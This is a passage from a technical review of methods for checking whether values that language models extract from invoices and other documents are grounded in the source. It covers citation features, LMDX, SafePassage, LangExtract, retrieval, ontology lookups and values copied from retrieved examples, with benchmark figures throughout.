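| Personal data in financial documents | 29 | 36.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
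| Emotions in online comments | 28 | 8.0% | 11.8% | 13.7% |

Definitions helped most with the company filings, whose accounting labels are hard to interpret from their names. On personal data in financial documents, all eight models did best without definitions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the definitions interfered with what the models had already learned about familiar labels. They had a language model write most of the definitions and then reviewed them, so some may also have differed from the original annotators' rules.

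Some of these scores are quite uncertain. The filings dataset consists of single sentences that average 0.3 labelled amounts each, so a typical sample of 100 would contain only about 30 right answers. In the emotions dataset, the right answer is always the whole comment, so it doesn't really test extraction.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that models mostly missed passages and seldom got the boundaries wrong, because a more lenient score, which allows small boundary errors, was on average less than three points higher. But for a passage under 100 characters, the lenient score allows an error of only one character at each end, so the small gap shows only that models are rarely off by a character or two. "Halden Marin" is three characters short of the full name and would fail both scores. So would a larger boundary error in one of their examples, where a model tagged "7 with autism, 8 with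 pervasive developmental disorder" and the words after it as the sample size, but the reference had only the two numbers.

### Citation features

Some providers build source locations into their services. Anthropic's *Citations* documents one such feature for the Claude models. Software splits the document into sentences, Claude writes an answer with references to the sentences that support it, and the software converts each reference into a location and the text found there. The location is a range of characters in plain text or a page number in a PDF. Developers can also divide the document themselves, which would suit invoices better because they have lines and hardly any sentences.

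The cited text comes from the document, but the model writes the value next to it. In the documentation's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Given a prompt for one line per field, the model writes "grass_color: green", with the first sentence attached to the word "green". No step in the procedure compares the value with the cited text, so a model could write the wrong name, "Halden Marine AS", and cite the line with the correct one.

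The documentation tells developers to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the service guarantees neither. It also warns that a prompt asking for only JSON may produce few or no citations. In May 2026, the documentation still stated that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents and that the service would reject a request that combined citations with an enforced schema. Anthropic had removed both statements by November, but that alone does not show that the service had changed.

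Evidence on how well the feature works comes mainly from Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic (2025) reported in its announcement that the feature improved recall by up to 15% compared with most systems developers had built themselves. The head of Endex, which makes software for financial firms, said that source hallucinations and formatting issues had fallen from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two kinds of error in the references and does not measure how often the values were right.

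A sentence or page number may still leave a reviewer searching for the value. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), of the software company LlamaIndex, tested whether systems could draw a box around it. Their benchmark of 370 business documents is also called *ExtractBench*, but it is unrelated to the one by Ferguson and colleagues. A field counts as grounded only if its value is correct and its box overlaps sufficiently with an accepted one:

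overlap = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

The overlap must be at least 0.5. If a system draws a box around the whole line "Total incl. 25% VAT: NOK 23,000.00" and the accepted box contains only "23,000.00", the field fails. The amount takes up 9 of the line's 34 characters, so the overlap is about 0.26.

The general-purpose models and coding agents in the test did not return boxes for individual words, so a user who needs those boxes has to use a specialised extraction service. LlamaIndex sells one, which ranked first for both accuracy and grounding in the company's own benchmark.

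### LMDX: a value and the line it came from

Perot and colleagues, who work at Google, had already made the comparison between value and location automatic in 2023. Their method, LMDX, used PaLM 2-S and Gemini Pro, models that are now old, but the design would work with any language model that can follow the format. It has five steps:

1. **Tag the lines.** OCR or a PDF reader supplies each line of text and its position on the page. The program writes the position of the line's centre after the text, as two numbers from 0 to 99. It splits long documents by page, and splits a page further if it exceeds the model's input limit.
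2. **Write the record.** The model receives the tagged lines and the schema. It writes each value followed by the tag of its line, and null for a field with no value.
3. **Look up the line.** The program finds the line with that tag.
4. **Check the text.** If the tag does not exist, or the value is not on that line character for character, the program discards the value.
5. **Vote.** The program repeats the extraction 16 times with some randomness, and chooses the most common answer for each field. Empty answers also count as votes.

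The invoice might enter the prompt like this:

```
Halden Marin AS 22|08
Invoice no. 7300418826015594 30|14
Invoice date: 14 March 2026 27|20
Due date: 13 April 2026 25|24
Hull inspection, net: NOK 18,400.00 32|52
Total incl. 25% VAT: NOK 23,000.00 32|58
```

For the supplier, the model should write "Halden Marin AS 22|08". The check would treat other possible outputs as follows:

| Field | Output | Line cited | Result of the check |
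|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Halden Marine AS | First | Discarded |
| Invoice number | 7300418862015594 | Second | Discarded |
| Purchase-order number | PO-48213 | Second | Discarded |
| Purchase-order number | 7300418826015594 | Second | Kept, but wrong |
| Total | 18,400.00 | Fifth | Kept, but wrong |
| Invoice date | 2026-03-14 | Third | Discarded, but right |

As with a source mask, the model has to extract the date as printed and leave the conversion to another program.

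The check seldom discarded anything when Perot and colleagues tested LMDX on TV stations' orders for political advertisements and on receipts. For the advertisement orders, text was missing from the cited line in 0.59% of completions when the model had no training on such documents, and in 0.09% after training on 200 of them. For the receipts, the rate was zero throughout. A completion contains many values, so the rate per value would be lower.

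The location was less reliable than the text. Without training on the advertisement orders, PaLM 2-S gave the right location for 88.2% of the values it had extracted correctly. The rest had the wrong location, which can happen when the same text appears on more than one line. The tag also does not distinguish between two copies of the same text on one line. An order for one day's advertising has the line "03/03/20 - 03/03/20", and the model's answers for the first and last day are identical. A reviewer can find the line but cannot tell which date the model used for which field.

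### Which parts of LMDX helped

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Perot and colleagues removed them one at a time, using PaLM 2-S on the advertisement orders after training on ten documents. The complete method had an F1 of 54.4%.

Writing explicit nulls for absent fields added 6.8 points compared with leaving those fields out of the record. Perot and colleagues suggest that nulls make each decision easier. A model that must write every field copies the next name from the schema and then chooses between null and an opening quotation mark, whereas a model that may skip fields has to choose which of the remaining fields comes next. Nulls also give the model a way to report that a value is missing, which is a separate advantage.

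Tagging lines with coordinates instead of plain line numbers added 15.0 points. Both identify the line, so the gain comes from the layout information in the coordinates. It was largest for tables, where the F1 for rows rose from 18.4% to 39.4%. For the gross amount, which is recognisable without its position, coordinates added only 0.4 points. They would probably help less with a contract, which is mostly continuous text, or with a model that receives an image of the page.

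The vote added 1.5 points. It mainly helped when some of a document's completions had a broken format, and no document failed altogether. It can also remove an occasional wrong value, but not one that appears in most of the model's 16 completions.

### The claim that LMDX discards all hallucinations

Perot and colleagues write that the check makes LMDX discard "all LLM hallucinations". This is true only if "hallucination" means text that does not appear on the cited line.

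In one of their own examples, an invoice from the TV station KXTV lists an invoice period, 25 November to 29 December 2019, beside the flight dates, 24 to 30 December, when the advertisements would run. The schema asked for the flight dates, but the model returned the start and end of the invoice period. OCR had joined the invoice period and the label "Flight Dates" into a single line, so the wrong dates appeared on that line exactly as the model wrote them and passed the check.

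These are misplaced values. Perot and colleagues say this kind of OCR error is a very common cause of mistakes and suggest giving the model an image of the page. That might help the model choose the right dates, but the check would still be a text search.

### SafePassage: a value, a quotation and two checks

LMDX cannot accept a date in a new format or a category that the document does not use. *SafePassage* (Barrow, Patel and colleagues, 2025) allows both by separating the value from the evidence. The model writes the value in whatever form the schema requires and copies a short supporting passage from the document. The program then checks that the passage exists and supports the value. The method needs no access to logits.

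For the invoice date, the model could write 2026-03-14 and quote "Invoice date: 14 March 2026". The program finds the stretch of the document most similar to the quotation and rejects the value if the character alignment score is below 0.6.

Barrow and colleagues chose this tolerant rule because models often altered the quotations. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on Canadian refugee decisions, many of which contain OCR errors. Even the best models quoted inexactly in 5% to 10% of cases, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 42%. Models corrected "o ctober 2007" to "October 2007", and in one case changed "chamb ers" to the French "chambres".

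These rates are far higher than LMDX's, but the two are hard to compare because LMDX's models had been trained on the format and copied pieces of single lines, while Barrow and colleagues used models without such training on noisier text. Small models can do worse than the best ones even on cleaner text. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark in which models quote the words that express an emotion, found that 12% to 16% of the quotations from its three worst models were not in the text, even when it ignored capitalization and punctuation.

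A cut-off of 0.6 is low enough to accept quotations with serious errors. In the earlier example, a charge with four wrong digits still scored 0.886. But after alignment, SafePassage replaces the model's quotation with the matching text from the document. If the model extracted a charge of 97,650.00 and quoted it with the same wrong digits, the next check would compare that value with the real line, which has 18,400.00.

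That check uses a scorer, a model that judges whether the passage supports the value. Barrow and colleagues tried ready-made models, GPT-4.1, and small entailment models that they trained themselves. In this table, precision is the share of flagged values that were really unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported values that the scorer flagged:

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
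| Ready-made entailment model | 0.319 | 0.210 | 0.253 |
| HHEM 2.1, a ready-made hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4.1 with instructions and three examples | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| Entailment model trained on 500 human judgments | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.822 |
| Entailment model trained on GPT-4.1's judgments, then the same 500 human ones | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.891 |

The best scorer therefore flagged about 85% of the unsupported values. An expert made the 500 judgments in two hours. The trained model overtook GPT-4.1 with 200 of them, and it costs about 2,000 times less to run.

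The ready-made models did so badly that the training was clearly necessary. The training and test examples covered the same few fields, such as judges, hearing dates and organisations, in the same kind of document, so an accounts department would probably have to label its own invoices to get similar results. The two hours do not include the roughly 40,000 judgments that GPT-4.1 supplied.

The pipeline can only check values that the model returned. If the model misses the due date, there is no quotation to check. Barrow and colleagues therefore describe SafePassage as a way to improve precision, and suggest combining several runs to find more of the values.

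### LangExtract

Google's open-source library LangExtract also locates text after the model has written it. The user describes the task and provides a few worked examples. The model returns a list of extractions, each with a type, text that should be verbatim, and optional attributes. The library then searches the document for the text and records where it starts and ends.

According to LangExtract's instructions, a model may copy a value from the user's examples instead of the document. If the library cannot find a value in the document, it leaves the value's location empty but keeps the value in the results. An invented "PO-48213" would therefore stay in the output unless the user filtered it out.

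A value can have a location in the document and still differ from the text there. *Alignment and Spans*, the guide to a version of the library for the Elixir programming language that follows Google's alignment rules, describes four results: the match is exact, the model's text contains more than the document does at that point, the wording is roughly similar, or the library finds no acceptable match. "Halden Marine AS" might count as a rough match for the supplier's name, in which case the library would give the location of the correct name but keep the model's spelling. The guide advises users who need verbatim text to compare the model's text with the document again. They could also copy the text from the recorded location, but after a rough match they would still need to check where it starts and ends.

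Attributes have weaker protection. If a user defines the country as an attribute of the supplier, the model can write "Norway" there, and the library does not search the document for it. The same guide calls attributes "not byte-grounded, untrusted". Google's announcement, *Introducing LangExtract*, presents added information as a feature and explains that the model may infer it from world knowledge. A field that must come from the document should therefore be an extraction with its own text.

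No independent benchmark seems to measure how accurately LangExtract locates values or how many errors its search catches. *Semi-Automated Knowledge Engineering and Process Mapping for Total Airport Management* (2026) applied it to a 16-page airport manual and audited the source reference for each extracted relationship. Such an audit can show whether every result leads back to a sentence, but measuring how much LangExtract contributes would require running the same model on the same documents with and without it.

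### The cost of rejecting values

Every check that rejects errors can also reject correct values. If Barrow and colleagues had required exact quotations, they would have lost at least 5% of the values from even the best models, often because the model had removed a stray space or corrected a capital letter. With Llama 4 Scout, they would have lost 42%.

A looser match keeps more values, but how much it helps depends on the documents. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract relationships from climate papers, with a supporting passage for each. The check rejected 7.74% of the passages when it required 80% similarity and 6.14% when it required 70%. Excluding passages from tables and figures, the rates were 1.44% and 0.63%. Most of the rejections therefore involved tables and figures, where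 the PDF conversion software may have arranged the text differently from the model. The study calls these rejection rates hallucination rates, but a passage can fail the match because of the conversion even if the model read the page correctly.

The share of a support scorer's flags that fall on supported values depends on how many errors there are to find. Only about 7% of the values flagged by SafePassage's best scorer were supported, but that test combined the output of nine models, including weak ones. A good model makes fewer errors, and about 95% of the values from o4-mini, the best model in the study, had proper support.

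To see what difference this makes, suppose that 250 of every 1,000 values in the test were unsupported. The published precision and recall would then mean that the scorer flagged 2.2% of the supported values by mistake. The second column applies the same rates to a model with only 50 unsupported values in 1,000:

| Per 1,000 values | 250 unsupported | 50 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported values flagged | 214 | 43 |
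| Unsupported values missed | 36 | 7 |
| Supported values flagged by mistake | 17 | 21 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 7% | 33% |

With the better model, a program that deleted every flagged value would lose one good value for every two bad ones it removed. A person reviewing the flagged values instead would have to check 64 and correct 43 of them. The starting figure of 250 is invented, but for any scorer that keeps the same error rates, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms as the extraction improves.

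A user can also accept more missed errors in return for fewer false alarms. The scorer trained only on human judgments had higher precision than the best scorer (0.950 against 0.928) but lower recall (0.724 against 0.857).

If the program replaces a rejected value with null, anyone who uses the record will conclude that the document has no such value, when the model may have found the right one and quoted it badly. Marking the field "needs review" instead avoids this.

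### Genuine quotations that do not support the value

Models can quote a real passage that does not support the value. In one refugee decision, a model recorded the hearing as private and quoted "date(s) of hearing" as evidence. In another, it extracted "iad file no." as the name of an organisation and quoted those words as evidence. Both quotations appear in the documents, so they would pass a text search. Rejecting the values would require checking what the quotations mean.

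Some studies measure only whether the quotation exists. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), which extracts information from accounts of aviation incidents, defines a grounding rate:

grounding rate = evidence passages found verbatim in the source / evidence passages generated × 100

The study notes that the grounding rate does not show whether a passage supports the extracted information, and measures accuracy separately. The rate also leaves out values given without a quoted passage. A model that filled six fields but quoted a passage for only one would have a grounding rate of 100% if that passage was exact.

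A quotation can also omit something important. One model quoted the French words for "date(s) of hearing" followed by "july 24, 2012", leaving out another date that the document gives between them, 2 February 2012. The quotation has 35 characters and omits 17, so if the alignment counts every skipped character, the score is 35/52, or 0.67, above the cut-off. SafePassage restores the missing words before the support check, so the scorer receives both dates. A reviewer shown only the model's version would not know that the document gives two.

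Very short quotations cause a similar problem. Barrow and colleagues' prompt asks for the value and one or two neighbouring words. On the invoice, "NOK 18,400.00" would be a poor quotation for the total because it omits the words "Hull inspection, net", which show that the amount is not the total. A scorer given only those characters has no good basis for rejecting it. Quoting the whole line would solve this, but the more text the model has to copy, the more likely it is to alter some of it.

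Even a whole line may not be enough. If a later page of the invoice corrected the total to NOK 21,500.00, the line with 23,000.00 would still appear to support the old amount. The scorer would need to see the later page to find the correction.

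## Retrieval of passages and reference lists

The extracting model can also lack a page it needs if a program chooses which parts of a document to send it. Choosing text this way is called retrieval, and adding the results to a prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Extraction systems use retrieval to select passages from a long document, to look up values in a reference list, and to add permitted values or solved examples to the prompt. Adding text to a prompt does not restrict what the model writes, so retrieval can lower the rate of invented values but cannot rule any out unless a program then looks up or checks the output.

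### Selecting passages from a long document

Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Isolated Dots*, describe a typical procedure:

1. A program splits the documents into overlapping chunks, here with a size of 512 and an overlap of 100.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors.
3. The program turns the request into a vector too, and computes its similarity to every chunk.
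4. The 50 most similar chunks go into the prompt, and the model fills in the schema from those.

The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Giving the model less text may help because there are fewer wrong dates and amounts to choose from, and because most of the models in Roig's study fabricated more as the input grew. It also costs less. But the search can miss a passage. Suppose a 200-page contract gives the notice period only in an annex, and the search doesn't return the annex. A model that doesn't invent a value will return null, which is correct for the text in the prompt but wrong for the contract, and a later check will have no value to examine.

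Leaving lucky guesses aside, for fields that the document contains:

accuracy = share of fields whose passage the search finds × accuracy when the model has the passage

If the search finds the right passage for 90% of the fields and the model gets 95% of those fields right, overall accuracy is 85.5%. A model that gets 88% right from the whole document would do better without retrieval. Retrieval is therefore less likely to improve accuracy when the model handles long inputs well.

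Retrieval worked better than giving models the full notes in a study of somewhat old models. Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, had six models determine 18 details, such as depression or homelessness, from hospital notes. Their system, CLEAR, lists the medical terms in the notes, keeps those related to the detail in question, adds synonyms, and retrieves 150 words on either side of each mention. The average F1 was 0.90 with CLEAR, 0.86 with embedding search and 0.79 with full notes. CLEAR used 1,100 tokens per note, compared with 6,100 for full notes.

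GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, was already an exception. On 13 of the details, it scored 0.90 with full notes, 0.88 with embedding search and 0.97 with CLEAR. CLEAR's score fell to 0.86 when Lopez and colleagues left out the search terms collected from the notes and used only those from a medical vocabulary and GPT-4. Doctors evidently use terms that are missing from both sources. The researchers also chose the test notes for these 13 details partly by keyword, which may have favoured CLEAR because it searches for terms.

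Results differ for newer models. Zhong and colleagues asked models to build tables from up to 13 documents at a time. The scores below are F1 for individual cells, with partial credit. Each pair gives the score with full documents first, then with retrieved chunks.

| Model | Research papers | Court judgments and laws | Company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2% / 32.7% | 40.1% / 19.6% | 46.3% / 44.5% |
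| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% / 23.1% | 39.0% / 28.6% | 46.7% / 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.7% / 34.2% | 49.7% / 22.1% | 41.6% / 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 58.6% / 28.5% | 50.4% / 31.0% | 39.9% / 34.2% |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | 55.2% / 33.3% | 55.2% / 31.9% | 38.4% / 41.4% |

Retrieval lowered every score on research papers and legal texts by 10 to 30 points. It helped two of the five models on company reports, but it had an unfair advantage there because many sets of reports exceeded the models' input limits, so the full-document setting cut off the end. About 19% of the financial answers first appear after the first 128,000 tokens.

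Some of the damage probably comes from the set-up, in which one search returned 50 chunks for a whole table, while the average legal table has 78.5 cells. A separate search for each field might find more, but would require more searches. Similarity of subject is also a poor guide to where a number is. For a request about "shareholder value creation", the search returned a passage in which the board says it is committed to shareholder value, and missed the earnings per share of $1.15 that the table needed.

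When models could read a table of contents and open sections one by one, scores on the long company reports rose from 39.9% to 62.0% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and from 46.7% to 60.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. On research papers and legal texts, this method often did worse than sending the whole document.

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models, but on answering questions about PDFs rather than filling in schemas. It gave each model images of the pages that hold the answer, the three pages that a search ranked highest, or all pages.

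| Model | Right pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1% | 37.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |

The weaker models did better with retrieval, while the strongest did better with all pages. In the all-pages setting, the program sent documents of more than eight pages in batches rather than in a single prompt, then had the model combine its findings. Some questions are about single-page charts, for which the three settings are identical, so the gaps on long documents must be wider than in these averages.

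There is less evidence from single documents and from medicine. In *LitMOF* (2025), retrieval from one chemistry paper missed several crystal-structure fields that the same prompt recovered from the full text. On questions about long patient records, *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found retrieval better, while *ClinTraceBench* (2026) found full records better overall but not on every task. Sending the whole document looks safer when it fits within a strong current model's context limit. Retrieval makes more sense with a small model, a tight budget or a document too long to send.

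### Looking up identifiers

Some fields require a value that no document would contain. The customer's accounts system may have its own number for each supplier, and Halden Marin AS doesn't print that number on its invoices. A model that has to fill in the field can only invent a number. Instead, the model can extract the supplier's name, and an ordinary program can look up the number in the supplier list.

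Biologists have the same need on a large scale, because their databases refer to diseases, genes and anatomical parts by identifiers from ontologies, which are structured lists of concepts. *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* (Caufield, Hegde and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that divides the work in this way. SPIRES turns the schema into a template and prompts the model to complete it. Given "garlic powder (2 tablespoons)", the model writes "garlic powder" as the food item and "2 tablespoons" as the amount. If a field has fields of its own, as the amount does, SPIRES prompts the model again with just that piece of text. It then looks up "garlic powder" in a food ontology, finds the identifier FOODON:03301844, and checks that it comes from a list the schema allows.

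Caufield and colleagues measured the benefit on 100 random terms from each of three ontologies. For the Gene Ontology, SPIRES with GPT-3.5 Turbo returned 98 correct identifiers. GPT-3.5 Turbo alone gave an identifier for all 100 terms, but only three were correct. For mouse anatomy, SPIRES got all 100 right, while the model alone kept giving identifiers from a human anatomy ontology.

The lookup depends on the name it receives. For disease terms, SPIRES found 97 identifiers with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 18 with the newer GPT-4 Turbo, in some cases because the term reached the lookup with words missing. For example, "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" became "skin damage".

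These were also the easiest possible inputs, because every term was worded exactly as in the ontology. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* (Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) reports a later test that comes close to a replication, with 1,820 signs and symptoms taken from descriptions of genetic diseases. An exact lookup in the Human Phenotype Ontology would have found only 438 of them, or 24%.

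Their program therefore retrieved the 20 most similar entries and had the model choose one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 85%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 51% to 88%. Always taking the most similar entry, without a language model, was 69% accurate. For "bilateral foot drop", the most similar entry was "bilateral clubfoot", a different condition, but GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly chose "foot drop".

Without the candidates, the models usually named the right concept but gave the wrong number. *From memorization to generalization* describes these identifiers as semantically arbitrary, which helps explain the errors, since nothing about reduced reflexes suggests HP:0001265. An invoice number is just as arbitrary, but the model can copy it from the prompt. In the test by Hier and colleagues, the model wrote the identifier itself even when it had candidates. If the model only chose an entry and a program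 filled in the number, a correctly chosen entry could not get the wrong number.

A lookup done this way guarantees that the identifier exists and belongs to the name the model extracted, but not that the name came from the document. From a title about "angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor" therapy, SPIRES extracted lisinopril, a drug in that class. Caufield and colleagues note that other literature supports the statement, but the title mentions only the class. A lookup would accept lisinopril because it is a real drug with a real identifier. Catching this error requires a comparison with the text, such as the quotation checks in the previous section.

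### Putting the list in the prompt

When the right code depends on judgment, a lookup by name may not be enough, and users often give the model the list of codes. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of added material. GPT-5 had to assign codes from the national catalogue that German hospitals use to bill for operations. The test covered 100 operations on meningiomas, tumours in the lining of the brain. A report counted as correct only if all its codes were right, including those for extras such as navigation equipment.

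| Added material | Correct reports | Mistakes | Of which hallucinated codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 132 | 105 |
| The official catalogue | 44 | 78 | 51 |
| Rules for coding meningioma operations | 79 | 21 | 8 |
| Phrases from earlier reports, with their codes | 70 | 35 | 2 |
| All three | 86 | 14 | 6 |

(The paper also counts 66 wrong reports in each of the first two rows, which doesn't fit with 44 correct ones.)

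The catalogue halved the hallucinations but did not increase the number of correct reports. Its 662 pages describe each code, but Lehmann and colleagues point out that it gives little help with interpretation. The rules and phrases supplied that help. However, they were written for one kind of operation, and the phrases came from 50 earlier reports at the same hospital, so another department would have to prepare its own.

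Lehmann and colleagues divide the hallucinations into "nonsense" codes, which do not exist, and "misuse", where a real code doesn't fit the operation. Across the five set-ups, these averaged 94 nonsense codes and 78 misused ones. Looking up every code in the catalogue would have caught all the nonsense codes but none of the misused ones, and a mask that permits only listed codes has the same limit.

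*Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* found that models without a reference list made both kinds of error when describing photographs of patients. Of the 117 terms GPT-4o gave, 34% did not exist in the ontology and 57% had the wrong identifier.

### Retrieving only the likely items

A reference list may be too long for the prompt or differ between customers. *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Béchard and Marquez Ayala, 2024) describes a system at the software company ServiceNow that faced both problems. The system turns a request such as "when a new issue arrives, log the time" into a workflow, a JSON list of steps for a computer to carry out. There are tens of thousands of possible steps, customers add their own, and some workflows also name a database table. A model can easily write a step or table that doesn't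 exist.

They trained a small search model to match requests with existing steps and tables, and added its suggestions to the prompt. These are the results for a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained once without suggestions and once with them:

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that do not exist | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Tables that do not exist | 20.6% | 4.2% |
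| Starting condition exactly right | 54.7% | 66.4% |
| Overlap with the right steps | 66.9% | 67.2% |

Invented steps almost disappeared, but the overlap with the correct steps hardly changed. The model seems to have replaced many of the invented steps with real ones that were also wrong.

On workflows from five other installations, the model trained with suggestions invented 6.6% of its tables when it received suggestions and 42.8% when the researchers withheld them. It invented about 2% of its steps in both cases. Without suggestions, it used only steps from its training data.

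The 15 steps suggested by the search included only 74% of those needed. In one case the search failed to suggest the step for sending a Slack message, and the model used a general notification step instead. When the search misses a passage in a long contract, the model might return a null, but here it wrote a plausible wrong value. The training may have made this worse, because the suggestions in the training examples always included every step needed, apart from the most common ones.

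Béchard and Marquez Ayala note that a grammar could ensure that every step exists, but would not help the model decide which steps a request needs. Grammars and retrieval therefore work well together. Their deployed product instead checks the output and marks any step that doesn't exist so that the user can fix it. The follow-up *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) extends retrieval to column names and values. For the phrase "every time a user becomes inactive", the system retrieves the user table, its "active" column and the value "false".

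The choice of retrieval library can greatly affect accuracy. In *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes*, Vithanage, Duong and colleagues (2026) retrieved definitions and labelled phrases to help Llama 3.1 8B find signs of frailty, malnutrition risk and agitation in nursing-home notes. Using one to five worked examples in the prompt made no significant difference, but replacing the retrieval library LangChain with LlamaIndex cut accuracy by 47% in the three-example version. Vithanage and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how the libraries split text, search it and assemble the prompt.

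### Values copied from retrieved examples

A model may also copy values from examples that a program retrieves and adds to its prompt. Suppose the accounts department's system retrieves the most similar earlier invoice and its finished record as an example. For the Halden Marin invoice, that would probably be last month's invoice from the same supplier, and its record might contain the purchase-order number PO-47750. The new invoice has no purchase-order number, but the model may copy the old one.

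PO-47750 would be harder to spot than the invented PO-48213. It has the right format, belongs to the right supplier and exists in the customer's order system, so a lookup there would accept it. This kind of error is more convincing when the example closely resembles the new invoice. A text search would catch it, but only if it searches the new invoice and not the whole prompt. A source mask must also be limited to the new invoice.

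Nobody seems to have measured how often models copy values from retrieved examples. The closest evidence concerns passages from other documents. *MatExtractBench* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on extracting the properties of named materials from scientific papers. In the main set-up, the search covered one paper at a time, along with any supplement. In another, earlier papers stayed in the collection. The average F1 was 21.6% for nanozymes (materials that act like enzymes) and 26.9% for solar cells in the main set-up, compared with 7.4% and 1.8% when earlier papers stayed in.

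Scores that low are a good reason to limit every search to the document being processed. They don't show how many values came from the wrong paper, because the search could also have returned passages from other papers instead of the right ones, leaving the model with nothing to extract.

A developer could easily measure leakage from examples by putting distinctive values in them, such as a purchase-order number that no real supplier uses, then running the system on documents where that field is absent and searching the output for those values. Using such values in place of real ones in everyday use would also make any copied value easy to reject.
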